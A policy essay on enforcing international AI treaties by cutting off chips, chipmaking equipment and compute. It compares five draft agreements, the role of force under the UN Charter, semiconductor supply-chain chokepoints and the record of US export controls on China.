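# Enforcing AI Agreements by Cutting Off Chips, Cloud Access and Other Supplies

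## Denial, force and what would count as stopping a race

Several research groups have drafted international agreements under which states would limit the most advanced artificial intelligence, much as arms-control treaties limit nuclear weapons. Every such agreement needs a way to respond when a member breaks it. If a member state expels the inspectors and starts training an AI system larger than the agreement allows, the international authority that runs the agreement has engineers and lawyers, but no troops and no powerful AI to counter the one being built. It can ask other states to stop supplying the project with chips, chipmaking machines, rented computing and energy. This is called denial, which means withholding what an actor needs to do something, as distinct from hurting it until it stops or destroying its equipment.

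### Races, chips and limits

In an AI race, states or companies hurry to build more capable systems because each expects the others to do the same. Even a government that would prefer everyone to slow down has a reason to cheat on an agreement, since whoever defects first may win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building treaty compliance into chips, estimates how much perceived risk it would take to deter cheating. If a state values winning about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and defecting first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning, a perceived 10% risk that the race ends in catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

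A rough calculation, simpler than the paper's own, shows why. Suppose the present balance is worth 1, a win 1.5, and either defeat or catastrophe 0. With a 75% chance of winning and no risk of catastrophe, defection is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is better than the present balance. A 10% risk of catastrophe lowers that to about 1.01, and the remaining advantage disappears because catastrophe is presumably worse than defeat. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. A government that values victory at three times the present balance would still defect at a 50% risk, and so would one that dismisses the risk altogether. Enforcement is mainly for governments like these, which prudence will not restrain.

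Hardware is the part of AI development that enforcers can control. Developers train an AI model by passing huge amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and correcting the weights a little at a time. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which specialised chips do in parallel. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and call the capacity to do it compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the usual legal device, a compute threshold, which is the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors must verify everything above that amount.

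*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, contains a full draft of such an agreement. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster stronger than 16 H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. One H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so sixteen would need at least a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. Ten thousand H100s running at half their rated speed would pass the upper threshold in a little over two days.

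Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a single cluster of a few. A state also can't prove to its rivals that it has deleted a model, because anyone with access can copy the weights, which take up around a terabyte for the largest open models. The timing of a cut-off therefore matters a lot. Refusing chips to a project in the middle of training may leave it unable to finish. Refusing them a week after training ends leaves the defector with the system and probably more than enough hardware to use it, though having fewer chips would still limit how many copies it could run at once. All of this assumes that capable AI will keep needing large clusters. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor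 of 3 to 60 each year, and at any rate in that range, cutting off chips becomes less effective over time.

Very few firms currently make the most advanced chips or the equipment used to produce them. These stages of the supply chain are chokepoints, because a buyer refused by the few suppliers has no adequate substitute for years. Denial at a chokepoint cuts an actor's supply of new chips, but the chips already in its data centres keep working unless someone has built in a way to switch them off.

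### Four responses to a defector

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Forcible action works by overcoming an opponent's strength, regardless of what the opponent wants. Coercion works through the opponent's wants and fears, so it requires that the opponent have something to lose and be able to avoid the pain by giving in. Schelling classed denying access as forcible, along with seizing and disarming.

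In the case of the runaway training project, stopping chip deliveries is denial, which slows the project whether or not the defector's leaders mind. If other states freeze the leaders' assets and stop buying the country's steel, that is economic punishment, which is meant to make the leaders prefer stopping but does not directly slow the training run. A threat is an announcement that such a measure will follow unless the defector complies. Physical destruction means wrecking the data centre with a missile, sabotage or malicious code. Like denial, it targets the defector's means rather than its motives, but it removes equipment the defector already has, whereas denial withholds equipment it has yet to get.

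The same act can belong under more than one of these headings because, as Schelling observed, the difference lies as often in the intent as in the means. In his example, a government that jails people to keep them off the streets measures its success by how many it has locked up, while one that uses jail as a threat hopes the cells stay empty. A chip embargo can likewise be meant as denial or as punishment. Only an embargo meant as punishment requires suppliers to be ready to lift it once the defector gives in, because a penalty that never ends gives the defector no reason to comply.

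Schelling also noted that force alone can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. The same limit applies to denial. Suppliers can keep new chips out by themselves, but readmitting inspectors, handing over existing chips and honestly deleting a half-trained model all require the defector's cooperation. Getting that cooperation takes a threat or a bargain.

The record of sanctions gives denial some modest support. In *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk report research on targeted United Nations sanctions in which measures meant to constrain a target or send a signal were effective 27% of the time, against 10% for measures meant to coerce a change of behaviour. The 27% combines constraining with signalling, so it does not isolate the effect of denial, and even these measures usually failed. Two of their other findings conflict when applied to AI. They find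 that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them, which favours stating the penalty explicitly in the agreement. They also find that sanctions work best when the target does not expect them, because a target that expects them stockpiles. An agreement that openly promises a chip cut-off therefore strengthens the threat but also gives every potential defector a reason to hoard chips.

### Armed force and the UN Charter

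International law also distinguishes denial from force. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council first determines that a threat to the peace exists. Article 41 then lets it order measures "not involving the use of armed force", including the complete or partial interruption of economic relations and communications. Article 42 permits action by air, sea or land forces if the Council considers that those measures have proved inadequate or would be inadequate. The Council can therefore turn to force without first trying an embargo, which matters in a fast-moving race. Under Article 48, member states carry out the Council's decisions, so there is precedent for an enforcement body with no standing army.

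The UN Charter divides these measures differently from Schelling. Article 41 covers both denial and economic punishment. Article 42 covers destruction, but it also lists blockade and "demonstrations" (threats made with ships and aircraft), which destroy nothing.

A trade embargo falls under Article 41 whatever goods it covers, but only part of it may be denial. Stopping chip sales to the defector is denial, while refusing to buy its coffee is punishment. A total embargo does both, and most of the harm falls on people who have nothing to do with AI. *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017), a United Nations University overview, distinguishes targeted measures from comprehensive ones for this reason. An embargo limited to the inputs of large AI projects would be about as targeted as sanctions can be, although hospitals and banks use the same chips.

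A naval blockade uses armed force to keep chips from arriving. It holds only as long as warships stand ready to stop a vessel that will not turn back, so the UN Charter places it under Article 42. Denial without force therefore depends on the firms and governments that would otherwise have sold the goods refusing to do so.

The hardest case is a command that disables a chip from a distance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists three possible enforcement tools: revoking the licences that let chips compute, triggering chips to deactivate themselves, and restricting trade. A chip might run on a licence that expires unless an authority signs a renewal. Refusing to sign is a form of denial, even though the chip sits in the defector's own building, because it withholds something the defector needs. A revocation order is a signed command that shuts down a working chip in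 the defector's territory which would otherwise have kept running. If a later command can restore the chip, this still looks closer to denial than to an attack, but if the order ruins the circuits, it is physical destruction. Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction, listing cyber operations to sabotage AI development with military strikes as last-resort "Protective Actions", separate from trade restrictions. The Charter, signed in 1945, offers little help here. Its closest provision is Article 41, whose measures include the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication".

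### Preventing, delaying, deterring

Whether these measures stop a race depends on what counts as stopping it. The most demanding standard is prevention, which means the defector never completes the forbidden system. A weaker standard is delay, which means the defector completes it later than it otherwise would have. Deterrence means that no state tries, because each expects to fail or to suffer for it. Denial can deter without any punishment, since a government that expects to run out of chips halfway has little reason to begin. Deterrence is the hardest of the three to observe, because a decade without attempts might mean that the agreement worked or only that no state wanted to break it.

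Preventing a breach outright is often impossible. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would have passed the threshold before the explanation was due. That would be a breach but not yet a disaster, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold below the level at which they expect danger. It is more sensible to judge prevention by whether the defector reaches the dangerous system, which may take a much larger run and leave more time to respond.

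The case for settling for delay goes back to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. An international agency would own the dangerous plants and spread them among countries. A state could still seize the plants on its soil to build a bomb, but the seizure would reveal its intentions at once and give other countries time to act before it had a weapon. On this view, delay is enough if the warning is reliable and the other countries can use the time effectively.

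The second condition is hard to apply to AI. In the report, the other nations could use the interval to take over the plants on their own territory and prepare for atomic war. The equivalent for AI would be for the remaining members to start forbidden training runs themselves, which would restart the race the agreement was meant to end. If superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe, a second builder makes matters worse. On that view, delay counts as success only if the time is used to halt the defector through negotiation, a tighter cut-off or, as a last resort, force.

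### Too weak to stop anyone, or too strong to dismiss

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version of the atomic proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) estimated that a state which seized a working plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch told the delegates that "to delay may be to die," and the plan demanded swift and certain punishment that no great power could veto. It also gave the international agency the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, on the ground that only the world's best-informed body could detect cheating. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the automatic punishment went much further than the earlier report had recommended. The plan failed in the face of Soviet opposition.

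The two proposals of 1946 show a dilemma that any AI agreement also faces. An authority that can only complain while a defector trains its system will fail when it is most needed. An authority with an army, or with the world's most powerful AI to police everyone else's, may be able to stop anybody, including members who later want to close it down. An authority is removable if its members can end it by an agreed procedure that it cannot block, and if its hold over supplies then ends as well. It is hard to see what, apart from its own good behaviour, would keep an unbeatable authority removable.

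Denial is attractive because it seems to offer a way to enforce an agreement without a central police force. In *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), states regulate AI at home under common standards, and a state that does not comply risks expulsion and the loss of advanced AI hardware and software. The power to refuse stays with the supplier states, which already use export controls, national laws that require a licence before listed goods may go to listed buyers. The central authority might only establish that a breach has occurred, and members who lost confidence in it could stop acting on its findings. For this to work, the cut-off must hurt a defector's project soon enough to matter, and it must not give whoever controls the chips the kind of power that members cannot remove, which the arrangement was designed to avoid.

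## Draft AI agreements that rely on cutting off supply

Five published designs, including Chips for Peace, would cut off AI supplies to a state that breaks the rules on AI. Three would let states keep developing the most capable AI under supervision. The other two would ban training runs above a certain size, and only one of those two would let its members use force if the cut-off fails.

### Supervision as a condition of trade

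*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, instead of individual companies or AI projects, if they met international oversight standards. Other states could deny an uncertified country AI inputs, such as specialised hardware, by banning their export. They could also punish it economically by refusing its goods if AI had played a part in the supply chain. This import ban could be very broad, because AI now plays some part in making a great many goods.

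The organisation would issue certificates and leave the penalties to its members. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state might have to adopt both bans to hold a certificate. A country that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would then risk losing its own supply, which gives suppliers a self-interested reason to comply.

Under O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, a central organisation would set common standards only for models with dangerous capabilities. Its experts would inspect members, members would assess each other, and powerful states such as the United States would add their own intelligence work. O'Keefe does not say who would vote on expelling a state that failed these checks, or by what majority.

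An expelled state would lose more than chips, because members would also share the benefits of AI. The countries that gain most would fund benefits for the others, such as subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that a state might collect shared chips and model weights, then defect and keep them. The form of the benefit therefore matters for enforcement. The host can end access to a model that runs in its own data centre, while a defecting state would keep any chips already delivered. But O'Keefe also wants recipient countries to lead in deciding what they get, and some will presumably prefer hardware they own.

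Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes export limits modeled on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set standards and monitor compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks only five suppliers would need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

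Nobody would have to prove that a state had defected. A country that never joined would get no chips, and one that expelled inspectors would presumably lose its supply once the agency could no longer vouch for it.

Belfield also argues that states can't easily stockpile these chips, because each generation goes out of date within years or even months. This argument is good if the aim is to stop a defector from competing with the leaders, but weaker if the aim is to keep everybody below a fixed limit, because old chips can still reach the limit more slowly.

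O'Keefe's and Belfield's proposals are both built around the United States and its allies. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, and Belfield considers an agency without China more likely than one with it. If China stayed outside, the state best placed to race ahead would never have promised to hold back. Belfield argued in 2024 that export controls already shut China out of the market for advanced chips, and that a Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer a way to relax them.

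### Bans on large training runs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would make oversized training runs technically infeasible as well as illegal. Its most distinctive tool is a renewal licence, which gives each chip a budget of operations that a regulator or treaty body can refuse to top up. The paper also includes a registry of chips, limits on production, and export controls. An international council might set the terms of the export controls, but national agencies would grant or refuse the export licences.

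Al Ramiah and colleagues attach separate penalties to each of these controls, including fines, loss of chipmaking components, international sanctions and confiscation of undeclared chips by customs officers. Governments could even restrict an offender's electricity or internet connection. The body that tracks chips might have no formal power over states, in which case it would only flag problems for regulators and suppliers to act on. Most of these penalties work better against a rogue company in a cooperative country than against a government that runs the forbidden project itself, because a government's customs officers will not confiscate its own chips.

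The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals more directly with governments. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that threshold and some of their weights were public, so the treaty would also limit further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It would restrict research into more efficient training methods as well. It would treat any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose.

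A higher limit gives suppliers more time to act before a breach, but it also permits more dangerous models. The ten thousand H100s that could pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about two days would need about 23 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup>, which Koopmanschap and Barten list as the limit in the Pause Button design, and more than six years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>, the limit in two other proposals they compare.

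An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve mid-sized training runs in writing. If the Council found that a state had broken the treaty, it could impose extra monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. But the Council would act only by consensus, and the draft does not require an accused member to step aside, so the Council could not find against the United States or China without that country's vote.

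The supply rules mostly avoid this problem with non-members. By default, members would refuse any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-member. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead, though the treaty's technical body would have to approve each transfer. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus even between members, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

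| Proposal | What it restricts | Who judges a state | What an offender loses | Strongest measure named | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | AI that falls short of international oversight standards | International AI Organization, by certification | AI inputs and export markets | Trade bans | Certification (implied) |
| O'Keefe | Frontier AI that falls short of common safety standards | Inspectors and fellow members; no voting rule | Frontier hardware and software, shared benefits | Expulsion | No procedure; membership open to most states that accept the terms |
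| Belfield | Frontier AI outside the agency's safeguards | International AI Agency | State-of-the-art chips | Refusal of chips | Suppliers reassess once the state complies |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training runs above a compute limit | Regulators or treaty bodies, depending on the control | Chip licences, components, chips | Sanctions and confiscation | A new licence, if the authority grants one |
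| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, large unmonitored clusters, some research | Executive Council, by consensus | Chips, chipmaking equipment, possibly existing hardware | Military action | Force ends when the activity stops; no terms for lifting sanctions |

### Why one draft allows force

The first four designs rely on peaceful measures. Even in the Pause Button design, a state confiscates only on its own territory, as law enforcement. Scher and colleagues go further with their Protective Actions. If credible evidence shows that anyone, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to, a member state may sabotage the project with a cyber operation, seize its chips or destroy them by military means.

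Except in an emergency, members should try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before they attack. The emergency exception could apply often, because a large cluster can pass the limit quickly. The attacking state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, but a non-member that is attacked has made no such promise.

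A member can act without the Council's permission. This avoids the veto that would otherwise protect the United States and China, but it also lets one government decide alone that the evidence is good enough. The Council reviews the operation afterwards, again by consensus, so either country could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

The main argument for allowing all this is that the agreement must not fail even once. Scher and colleagues credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea left the treaty and continued its weapons program under sanctions. They think a similar record for superintelligence would be a disaster, because they consider even one such system as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. They also expect some leaders to believe, wrongly,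 that superintelligence would benefit them. Such leaders might put up with a trade embargo to get it, so the threat has to include physically stopping the project.

Their decision to let existing AI chips keep running for permitted uses is a further reason they need a response that works faster than an embargo. They concede that this decision could make breakout time, the time a defector needs to build the forbidden system, too short for others to react. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the useful services the chips provide.

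Other arms-control agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues prefer to write it into the agreement, to make the consequences clear to a would-be defector and to limit when members may attack.

The strength of this argument depends largely on whether a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would threaten everyone. O'Keefe and Belfield want frontier AI development to continue under supervision. In their schemes, a rule-breaker may be dangerous and is certainly an unfair competitor, but that is a weak justification for bombing a data centre.

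Al Ramiah and colleagues also warn that humans could permanently lose control of AI, but they rely on chips that stop working without permission. Scher and colleagues doubt that such chips will arrive soon. They cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate appeared. If the world's data centres already ran on these chips, the case for airstrikes would be considerably weaker.

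The precedents the draft cites for sabotage and military action also don't show how anyone would stop the United States or China, the two countries most able to break the treaty. They include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. The United States took part in all three (reportedly, in the case of Stuxnet), and each target was far weaker than the United States.

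### From detection to a cut-off

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, including the Pause Button paper and the draft treaty. Only three include export controls on AI chips, and only two on chipmaking equipment. The comparison covers events only up to the point where inspectors detect a violation. The paper acknowledges that it does not specify what response should follow or what would make it a deterrent. It also leaves open what should trigger a response and who should run the system.

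The draft treaty fills part of this gap. It has a timetable for complaints, a body that rules on them and a list of penalties. The accused state has five days to explain itself, and if the Council orders an inspection, the state must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Council has no deadline for reaching a decision after those five days, and no rule links a particular breach to a particular penalty. If the Council called for sanctions, members would still have to work out which goods to withhold, and when. A government planning to defect would therefore not know how soon its chip deliveries would end.

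The other designs include less detail about procedure, but some of them need less. A licensed chip stops working when its budget runs out, unless somebody renews it. Under Belfield's agreement, suppliers may ship chips only to countries that the agency has found compliant. In both cases, supply continues only if an authority keeps approving it, so a violator can lose supply through delay or deadlock. Under the draft treaty, deadlock also keeps outsiders from getting supplies, because they start without access. But it protects a member accused of cheating, because penalties require a decision that the Council may never reach.

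Under automatic cut-offs, a country that has done nothing wrong could lose its supply because an agency is slow or a rival blocks its certificate. An agreement could reduce that risk with deadlines for renewal and a way to appeal, but a defector could exploit these safeguards by filing an appeal and training its model while the appeal was pending.

### Getting back in, and getting out

A defector has more reason to stop if stopping restores its supply. Belfield is the most explicit about restoring supply, saying that a refusal of chips need not be permanent and that the participating states can reassess a country that comes into compliance. But this doesn't guarantee that supply will resume. A government deciding whether to shut down a project would want to know who conducts the reassessment, how long it takes and whether one hostile supplier can hold it up.

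The draft treaty requires military or cyber action to end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, or once the target verifiably gives up its chips. It sets no such conditions for ending sanctions or resuming chip sales, so a state under sanctions has to negotiate them.

Scher and colleagues give much more specific rules for leaving. A member may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under an arrangement the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions if it tries to build superintelligence. They considered making exit harder with switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's chips, but left this out to keep the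 enforcement measures minimal.

Requiring a state to surrender its hardware would close a loophole in Chips for Peace, under which an expelled state keeps the chips it already has. But this works only if the state cooperates, and a government that has decided to race has good reason to keep its chips and skip the year's notice.

Readmission raises a similar difficulty, because a state could break the rules, finish training a forbidden model, and then declare itself compliant to get its supplies back. The Council could first require the state to hand over its existing hardware. But the state could not prove that it had deleted the model, so new chips delivered after readmission might be used to run it.

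## Cutting off new chips and the equipment to make them

A country can get more AI chips by buying them or making them. Suppliers can slow it within weeks by refusing to sell it finished chips, but only if it has no chip industry of its own. Refusing to sell it chipmaking machines takes much longer to have an effect, because the machines it already owns keep working. Over several years, however, the effect is hard to avoid, because a few of these machines are among the hardest products in the world to make.

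### From design software to server

Engineers use specialised software to arrange the tens of billions of transistors in an AI chip's design. Most of this software comes from three firms: Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, and Siemens EDA, an American business with a German owner. Cutting off the software would work slowly and incompletely, because designers can go on using a copy they already have, with or without a valid licence, and they mainly need new versions when a factory changes its manufacturing process.

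The design then goes to a factory, or fab, which prints it onto a silicon wafer one layer at a time. A lithography machine projects each layer's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more. Light of a shorter wavelength can print smaller transistors, so more of them fit on a chip. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

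Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine runs in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. It produces the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the laser respectively, and an ASML subsidiary in California builds the light source. A rival would have to reproduce all of these parts and get them to work together around the clock.

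Chinese engineers are still far from that. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, describes a prototype from a Shanghai start-up that is three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, while ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use EUV in volume, and the light source is only one part of the machine. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it had made no chips by August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China about where ASML was that year. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began mass production with EUV fifteen years later, in 2019. Chinese engineers will probably move faster because they already know that such a machine can work, but even at twice ASML's pace, China would not reach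 mass production with EUV until about 2034.

TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. SMIC, China's leading fab company, has to work without EUV. It prints a single layer in several passes with a DUV machine, which gives finer detail than a single pass but adds steps, cost and defects. In a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, the research group Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade. SMIC is also slower. According to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Huawei's Ascend AI chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three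 months for similar work at TSMC.

A processor is of little use for AI unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides that speed by stacking memory chips and connecting them through thousands of tiny vertical wires. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American company Micron had 18% (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding), according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

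HBM is hard to copy mainly because a stack works only if every layer does. If each of eight layers has a 97% chance of being sound and properly bonded, 78% of stacks work, but at 90% per layer, only 43% do. Manufacturers can eventually fix this with time and money, so HBM is easier to replace than EUV. The Investor, a Korean business site, reports an estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is three to five years behind the leaders.

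Next, a packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a slab of densely wired silicon. Koopmanschap and Barten say that no company matches TSMC's packaging scale or yield, the share of output that works. But packaging gives little leverage over China, which has done the world's routine chip packaging for decades. Epoch AI finds that export controls don't cover most chip-bonding machines, which come from firms such as EV Group and Besi. Last, an assembler puts the chips into servers. Many companies in many countries can do this, so it isn't a chokepoint, and finished servers are also easy to resell.

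| Stage | Main suppliers | Where | Concentration | How far China is from a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | Three firms sell most of it | Unclear; old copies keep working |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Sole maker | Probably the 2030s |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 98.7% | First machines in 2026; large numbers perhaps mid-2030s |
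| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Almost all | SMIC is held at 5–7 nm until about 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nearly all revenue | Three to five years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | No rival of similar scale | Closer; large domestic firms and open access to many tools |
| Servers | Many | Many | Low | Already there |

### Keeping an existing factory running

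Refusing to sell new machines leaves the old ones in place, but a fab also uses up supplies every day, including helium and other gases. Photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, may be the best target. Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the type that advanced immersion machines need (James 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*), and most of the rest comes from Japan. Photoresist also goes bad, usually within about a year, so a government can't stockpile it the way it can chips. Japan might therefore be able to slow SMIC's existing lines sooner than the Netherlands could. The 1% figure somewhat overstates Japan's leverage, because it measures what Chinese firms sell while fabs can still buy the better Japanese product. If Japan cut off supplies, SMIC would presumably accept a worse coating and throw away more chips.

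Lithography machines need constant adjustment and replacement parts, and much of this support comes from the manufacturer's own engineers. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and American toolmakers pulled staff out of some of them. The ban did not stop SMIC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But the ban was a weak test of cutting off support, because engineers of other nationalities could keep working there. If every supplier withdrew at once, a fab's output would probably decline over months as parts wore out, and the fab could keep some machines running by stripping others for parts.

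A supplier may also be able to disable a machine remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do this to the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. This would keep an invader from using TSMC's best equipment, but it would not affect SMIC, which has no EUV machines. A defector that owned EUV machines could disconnect them from outside networks before breaking the agreement, though it would then have to maintain them without the maker's help.

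### How one state's law reaches foreign factories

An export control ordinarily covers goods leaving the country that imposed it. American law also covers some goods made abroad, under two rules. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product needs a US licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule covers even goods with no American parts, if their maker used certain American technology, software or equipment to produce them.

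Suppose a European firm sells China a $50 million machine containing $10 million of controlled American components. Those components make up 20% of the machine's value, which is below the usual *de minimis* limit. But if the firm built the machine with listed American software, the foreign direct product rule may still require a licence. The same rule can cover a chip that a Chinese company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC's fabs use many American tools. The United States used the rule in 2020 to end TSMC's direct sales to Huawei.

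Foreign firms obey largely because they need American supplies themselves. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that the United States creates 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, Europe 24% and Japan 24%. Few advanced fabs could run without the American share, or without the European or Japanese share, so those governments could in principle write similar rules. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would extend American authority over foreign-made equipment and encourage allies to adopt matching controls.

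The law only works if the seller knows who the buyer is. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company. The Decoder cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies (unpackaged chips) from TSMC this way. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls include no way to check who uses a chip after it is sold or whether it has passed through a third country.

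An agreement could rely on these rules to get a hesitant supplier to cooperate quickly. But US officials would then make the decision, and the rules would not help if the United States were the defector. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, each of the five supplier states would restrain its own firms. This arrangement would take longer to negotiate, but it could work against any one of the five, at least for the goods that the other four supply.

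### The controls on China since 2022

The nearest thing to a full-scale test of chip denial began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips above certain performance limits and of the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the United States tightened the limits a year later to cover them. Japan and the Netherlands, which had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, added their own equipment controls. In December 2024 the United States added advanced HBM to its restrictions.

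China could still buy a great deal. Weaker Nvidia chips remained legal for much of the period, as American policy kept changing. Many immersion DUV machines and most of the equipment for stacking and bonding chips also remained legal. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, though a bill passed by the House of Representatives would close that gap.

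Delay and advance warning weakened the memory controls in particular. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the rule took effect. That was enough for one or two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The ban therefore took nearly two years to take full effect. The firms stockpiled because they saw the ban coming, as research on United Nations sanctions would suggest. To cut off supply quickly, an agreement would have to limit in advance how much memory members can hold.

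Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users reach remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. This estimate combines smuggling with remote access, which is mostly legal, so we can't tell from it how many chips were smuggled into China. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, and US officials suspect it of smuggling some of them into China. Epoch AI puts the price of a top Nvidia chip at roughly $40,000, so $4.6 billion would buy on the order of 100,000 chips.

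Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long maintained that there was no evidence of smuggling, but in December 2026 he conceded to Congress that some chips had ended up in China and said Nvidia had not known (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). A day later he told a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a supply chain with many tiers of resellers (Cirrone 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). McGuire points out in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that it is still not known how many chips were diverted.

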